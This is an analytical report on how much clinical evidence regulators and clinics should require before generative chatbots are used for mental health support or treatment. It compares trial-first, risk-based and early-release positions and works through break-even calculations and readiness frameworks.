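| Generative wellness product | Helps with stress or everyday wellbeing | None before release, if it is low-risk and its maker makes no medical claim | Mostly tests of replies. Trials of similar tools show no advantage over a workbook or ChatGPT |
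| General chatbot | No mental health claim | None from the FDA | One short trial with a benefit on one of two depression scales. Developers' own safety tests, and cases of harm at an unknown rate |
| Generative treatment for depression | Treats the condition | Authorisation based on clinical evidence, with no specific guidance yet | No authorised product. Therabot beat a waitlist while staff checked its replies |
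| Digital therapies that NICE has evaluated (England) | Treat or help manage a mental health condition | For routine use, normally a good interventional study. For early use, a plan to fill the gaps | 78 studies of 30 products, 42 of them randomised. Five products had no relevant study |

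## Choosing how much evidence to require

American rules require clinical data for treatment claims but not for wellness claims. Critics of these rules disagree about how to change them. Some want controlled trials before any chatbot acts as a therapist, some want requirements that rise with risk, and some would release products earlier and watch them closely.

### Trials before any therapeutic use

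The consumer group Public Citizen takes the strictest position. In *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, Abrams asked the agency to require large randomised trials with strong comparison groups, and to place therapy chatbots in Class III, the highest-risk class, by default. Abrams notes that the FDA authorised a video game for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that, in Abrams's view, does little for most symptoms, and that it has yet to fully correct the performance standard for pulse oximeters, which often misread blood oxygen in people with dark skin. The oximeters are the more useful comparison because a chatbot could also work well on average and still fail one group of patients.

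In a letter to the FDA, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) asked for results by demographic, cultural and diagnostic group, and for evaluation with established scales such as the PHQ-9, not just generic language benchmarks. Craven (2025), in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*, reports that the association's Brooke Trainum told the FDA's advisers there was no high-quality evidence that generative models deliver effective mental health care. The Therabot trial had come out that March, so Trainum presumably did not think one waitlist trial was enough.

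Szoke and colleagues turn the strict position into criteria. A tool would have to meet the 1990s standard for a "well-established" therapy (two randomised trials or the equivalent) and show that it caused no harm. Clinicians would read a sample of several hundred conversations and confirm that the tool did what its maker intended 80 to 100 per cent of the time. The maker would have to state which patients and settings the trials covered. Szoke and colleagues note that after psychologists adopted the original standard, the number of trials designed to meet it grew quickly. The standard may have caused this growth, since researchers are more likely to run a trial if they know what result would count, but the timing doesn't prove it.

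Two of these criteria need more work. An 80 per cent threshold allows one reply in five to miss its purpose. That may be tolerable in a mood check-in, the example Szoke and colleagues give, but not in a reply to someone who is suicidal. No trial can show that a tool causes no harm, only that a particular harm is rarer than some rate (by the 3/n rule), so the standard has to specify both the harm and the rate.

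### Requirements that rise with risk and autonomy

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 favours this approach, and the AMA has also called for risk-based oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of language models, supports it too and makes a good argument against sharp category lines. If a small difference in how a maker describes a product greatly changes the evidence required, makers will design products around the line and pay less attention to the actual risk. The American wellness policy already has this effect.

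The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It would judge risk by what happens between the output and any clinical action. A tool that gathers information for the next appointment leaves time for a doctor to catch an error, but one that recommends changing a dose today may not. The test is sensible, though it works against the makers of unsupervised therapy chatbots, because nobody checks the reply before it reaches the patient.

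Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, match evidence to four levels of medical language model: tools that give information, tools that transform or combine it, decision support, and supervised agents. A chatbot that treats depression without a clinician would be above the highest level. The FDA's advisers hesitated to recommend even a prescription chatbot for patients at higher risk unless a clinician oversaw its use, according to RAPS's *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (2025).

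Any risk-based scheme depends on someone classifying the product honestly. Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) recommends requiring companies to designate the products they design for therapeutic use, and appointing a trusted outside evaluator. Developers would also have to give testers access to the models that users talk to, because K-Bench and similar studies did not have that access.

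The principle that evidence should be proportionate to risk is easy to accept because it leaves open the hard decisions about how much evidence each risk requires. Someone who wants two randomised trials of a depression chatbot and someone who wants a supervised pilot can both say they follow it.

### Early release with close monitoring

The developer ieso, which makes Velora, a digital programme for anxiety and depression, argues for early release in an article for Behavioral Health Tech. It says that a company running a randomised trial has to stop changing its app, because an update might invalidate the result, and that repeating the trial after every model update would be unsustainable. According to ieso, most companies therefore stop improving their products and start selling them, while users leave safe but dull programmes for general chatbots.

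ieso tests each update on simulated patients, releases it only if it meets strict thresholds for safety, quality and fidelity, and can reverse it after release. Software then monitors both sides of each conversation, clinicians review the replies it flags, and questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 track users' symptoms. The company wants regulators to approve companies that have good processes, rather than approving fixed products, and wants insurers to fund pilots.

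The point about updates is right, and ieso still calls trials essential for finding out which parts of a treatment work. Its proposal mainly concerns products that deliver protocols other researchers have already validated. But the main uncertainty is whether a chatbot still delivers the protocol, with the same benefit, and falling PHQ-9 scores can't settle that without a comparison group. Approving companies would not have helped much with Tessa either, because the company that added the untested feature already had a properly tested chatbot.

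ieso cites Pear Therapeutics, which pursued FDA approval and then went bankrupt, as evidence that the present system fails. But ieso also says Pear failed because adoption lagged and insurers did not pay. That is a better argument for paying for effective products than for requiring less evidence.

### The access argument

The strongest reason to require less evidence is that many people have no good alternative. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the popularity of chatbots partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and an insurance system that discourages providers from accepting insured patients. Vaile Wright, who works for the association, told the FDA's advisers about a survey in which 48.7 per cent of respondents with a mental health condition had used a language model for psychological support within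 a year. That figure would overstate use among patients generally if the survey mainly reached people who already used chatbots. Parks and colleagues quote a patient who thinks some people find it easier to write about their feelings than to talk about them. They conclude that withholding digital tools may be riskier than offering them.

The need is real, but a particular product may not meet it. For people who would otherwise get no care, a waitlist trial makes the right comparison, so Therabot's result supports giving them access to Therabot with staff checking its replies. For people who would otherwise use ChatGPT, the closest evidence is the ChatMind trial, which found no significant difference between a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT. Advocates sometimes compare a product's benefits with no care and its risks with an unregulated chatbot, but a fair assessment would use the same alternative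 for both.

The argument also assumes that the people who use the product are the ones without care. Abrams questions this by asking why people with serious diagnoses refuse standard treatment. Cost, distance and shame are plausible answers, and a chatbot might help with all three, but refusing therapy is different from being unable to get it. Some users also already have a therapist. Epocrates describes an April 2026 survey in which American psychologists reported on patients who used chatbots. Sixty-eight per cent said that these patients felt supported or validated, 36 per cent reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15 per cent reported distorted thinking or delusions. The survey can't show how common these problems are among patients, because the figures are percentages of psychologists and only 6.3 per cent of those invited completed it.

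The patient told Parks and colleagues that the alternative was to receive nothing, but also said, "I would never trust these chatbots in the hands of the average consumer." This patient knew enough about therapy to know what to ask for and how to word it. A trial with ordinary patients would show how much that knowledge matters.

A strict evidence requirement probably pushes some people towards untested tools, for example when a scripted app closes and its users move to ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. In the United States, though, dedicated wellness chatbots are already on sale without FDA review, and many people still choose general ones, presumably because they are free and familiar. Requiring less evidence for treatment claims would not change that. *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, from the Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity,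 describes growing use alongside "very real and present safety risks". This is at least as good a reason to ask more of general chatbots as to relax the requirements for treatment claims.

Approval can also attract people to a product. Once doctors prescribe it and insurers pay for it, patients will trust it more than an app they found themselves, so an ineffective approved product could do more damage than an ineffective unapproved one.

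### Effects on later trials and other care

A company has more reason to run a trial before release, when a good result lets it enter the market, than afterwards, when a bad result could drive customers away. Recruitment also becomes harder after release, because people who can download the product have little reason to accept a 50 per cent chance of going without it. The American wellness market fits this pattern, since makers there mostly publish tests of their products' replies.

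Companies can still have an incentive to run a trial after early release if payment ends when the trial fails, as it does in Germany. Small companies may reasonably say that they can't afford a trial without revenue. A public body or an insurer could then pay for it, which would also make the trial more independent.

Legal liability could also give companies a reason to look for harm before release, because they would expect to pay for it. The American Psychiatric Association asked the FDA to shift liability from clinicians and health systems to developers. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that many medical groups made a similar request in their comments on the 2026 paper. But people rarely sue over harm they don't recognise, such as months spent with a chatbot that didn't help them, and a company that fears lawsuits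 may prefer not to keep records that would reveal harm.

*Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Society for Digital Mental Health, 2026) warns that if a tool delays someone from seeking help, replaces something more effective or gives a false sense of progress, the indirect harm can be as serious as direct harm. The paper still describes a possible role for these tools as interim support when ordinary services are unavailable.

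Displacing therapy can cancel a chatbot's benefit even when most of its users would otherwise have had no care. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot helps 10 more people per 100 than no care does, but 15 fewer per 100 than a therapist does. It breaks even when 40 per cent of its users would otherwise have seen a therapist, because in every 100 users it then helps 6 more of the 60 who would have had no care and 6 fewer of the 40 who would have seen a therapist. If it helps only 2 more people per 100 than no care does, it breaks even at about 12 per cent. A maker that never asks users what care they would otherwise have had can't know whether the share who would have seen a therapist is above or below the break-even point.

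### A break-even calculation

A similar calculation shows how much serious harm a clinic could accept when it replaces a scripted tool with a generative one. The figures are again hypothetical. Let b be the number of additional people helped per user, and w the number of such benefits that one serious harm would cancel out. The tolerable extra rate of harm is

h = b / w

If the generative tool helps 2 more people per 100, b is 0.02. If one serious harm is as bad as 100 benefits are good, w is 100, and h is 0.0002, or 2 per 10,000 users. Among 10,000 users, 200 more people would benefit and 2 more would be seriously harmed. To rule out a harm rate that high by the 3/n rule, about 15,000 people would have to use the tool without a serious harm.

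| Extra people helped per 100 | Benefits that cancel one harm | Tolerable extra harms per 10,000 | Users needed with no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 150,000 |
| 0 | Any number | 0 | No number is enough |

Doubling the benefit has the same effect as halving the weight on harm, but people can reasonably disagree much more about the weight. Someone might set it at 10 for a brief hospital admission and at 1,000 or more for a suicide, which changes the number of users required by a factor of 100 or more. No trial can determine the right weight. Patients should have a say in it, particularly since the people harmed are not the people who benefit. The confidence level matters much less. Moving from 95 to 99 per cent raises the requirement from 15,000 users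 to about 23,000.

The size of the benefit matters most when it is close to zero, because then there is almost nothing to weigh against any additional harm. No trial has yet shown that a generative tool reduces symptoms more than a scripted one, so a reviewer can't assume that it helps 2 more people per 100. A benefit that small would also be very hard to prove. If 45 per cent of people improve with the scripted tool and 47 per cent with the generative one, a trial needs about 9,700 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 55 per cent improve with the generative tool, about 390 per group are enough. A large benefit is therefore easier to detect, and it can also justify accepting a greater risk of rare harms.

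The figure of 15,000 is also optimistic. A tool that harms 1 user in 10,000, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of harming none of 15,000 users. Studies need far more people to detect harms that also happen without a chatbot. If 10 in 10,000 people would have a serious event without the tool, detecting a rise to 12 in 10,000 would take roughly 430,000 people per group.

The calculation can also include the access argument. If half the users would otherwise have turned to a general chatbot that seriously harmed 4 in 10,000, moving them to the new tool would prevent 2 serious harms per 10,000 users. With the same benefit, the tool could then cause up to 4 serious harms per 10,000 users without doing more harm than good. But nobody knows how often general chatbots cause serious harm, so a maker can't claim this allowance without evidence.

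### Published readiness frameworks

Several groups have published frameworks for judging whether an AI tool is ready for mental health care. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* summarizes two of them. FAITA-MH covers credibility, user experience, user agency, equity and inclusivity, transparency, and crisis management. READI covers safety, privacy and confidentiality, equity, effectiveness, engagement, and implementation.

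The important difference for a buyer is that only READI has a separate criterion for effectiveness. Reviewers can apply much of FAITA-MH by using the product and reading its documents, so it is convenient for comparing wellbeing apps. It is less suitable for a product that claims to treat depression. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, by FAITA-MH's developers, describes the various academic initiatives as a patchwork.

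Either framework can make a product look readier than it is. *A Prompt Engineering Framework* matches each part of its own chatbot design to criteria in both. This shows that the designers have thought about safety or effectiveness, but a product can have a feature listed under every criterion without any data from patients. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* lists 13 representative mental health models and marks only Therabot as validated with real patients.

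Other frameworks are more specific. Suhas and colleagues propose five technical tests to fill gaps that READI identifies, and cite evidence that models with high refusal rates can still miss factual errors in clinical documents. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, proposes a minimum standard for validation, safety, equity, economic value, adoption and accountability, with measurable results for each. Models for screening, triage or predicting relapse would have to perform consistently in patients from different places and periods before any live use. That standard is demanding, but it suits predictions better than conversations because researchers can check predictions against what happened.

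The most useful question for a clinic that already has a scripted tool is whether AI would provide a clinically meaningful benefit beyond it. Kang, Lee and Gim (2026), in *A Responsible AI Readiness Framework for Digital Self-Management Platforms*, studied a rule-based program for people with acid reflux. Their "AI necessity gate" allows developers to add AI only if it provides such a benefit, specified in advance. Neither FAITA-MH nor READI has a heading for this. Kang and colleagues also found that 18 of the program's 20 fixed "mission" statements needed revision, so a clinic shouldn't assume that scripted text is sound just because someone could have checked it.

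### Minimum evidence for each role

The table applies the three positions to the roles a chatbot can play. None of their supporters has specified what evidence to require for every role, so many entries are inferences from their general arguments. Every entry assumes that the finished product has been tested in long conversations and with suicidal users, even though no set of tests can cover everything users might say.

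| Role | Trials first | Risk and autonomy | Early release | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tests of accuracy and crisis responses | The same tests | The same tests, then monitoring | Agree |
| Wellbeing support | Safety tests, and a controlled trial if the conversations amount to therapy | Safety tests, with more evidence as replies become directive | Simulated conversations, gradual release and monitoring | Agree on safety tests, disagree on when support becomes therapy |
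| Aid between therapy sessions | Two randomised trials of therapy with and without the aid | Fidelity tests and one comparative study | Fidelity tests and a supervised pilot | Disagree on whether a comparison must come before release |
| Treatment with a clinician | Two independent randomised trials against an established treatment | At least one randomised trial with an active control | Fidelity tests, a supervised pilot and continuous outcome data | Disagree most |
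| Treatment without a clinician | The same trials, plus long-term safety data, in adults first | Large independent trials, including a comparison with supervised use | No release yet without human oversight | Agree that current evidence is insufficient |

The agreement in the last row may be surprising, but ieso also writes that AI shouldn't operate without active human involvement, "at least not yet". Szoke and colleagues suggest comparing an established therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder with and without an AI homework aid, which is much easier than testing a stand-alone AI therapist.

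The main dispute is therefore about supervised use, where a clinic could combine a trial with an early release. Suppose 2,000 suitable patients want a new chatbot and the clinic caps the first release at 1,000. It could assign the places by lottery, give everyone its usual care, and have clinicians supervise the chatbot's users. With 1,000 people in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit if the chatbot helped about 6 more people per 100. Even if no chatbot user came to serious harm, the clinic could rule out only rates of serious harm above about 3 in 1,000, so it should cap the next release too. The contract for the chatbot would end payment on a fixed date unless the results were good. Public Citizen would probably still want the trial to finish before any sale, and ieso might object to keeping the model unchanged for several months. But some patients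 would get access sooner than under a strict ban, and the clinic would find out whether the chatbot helped them.
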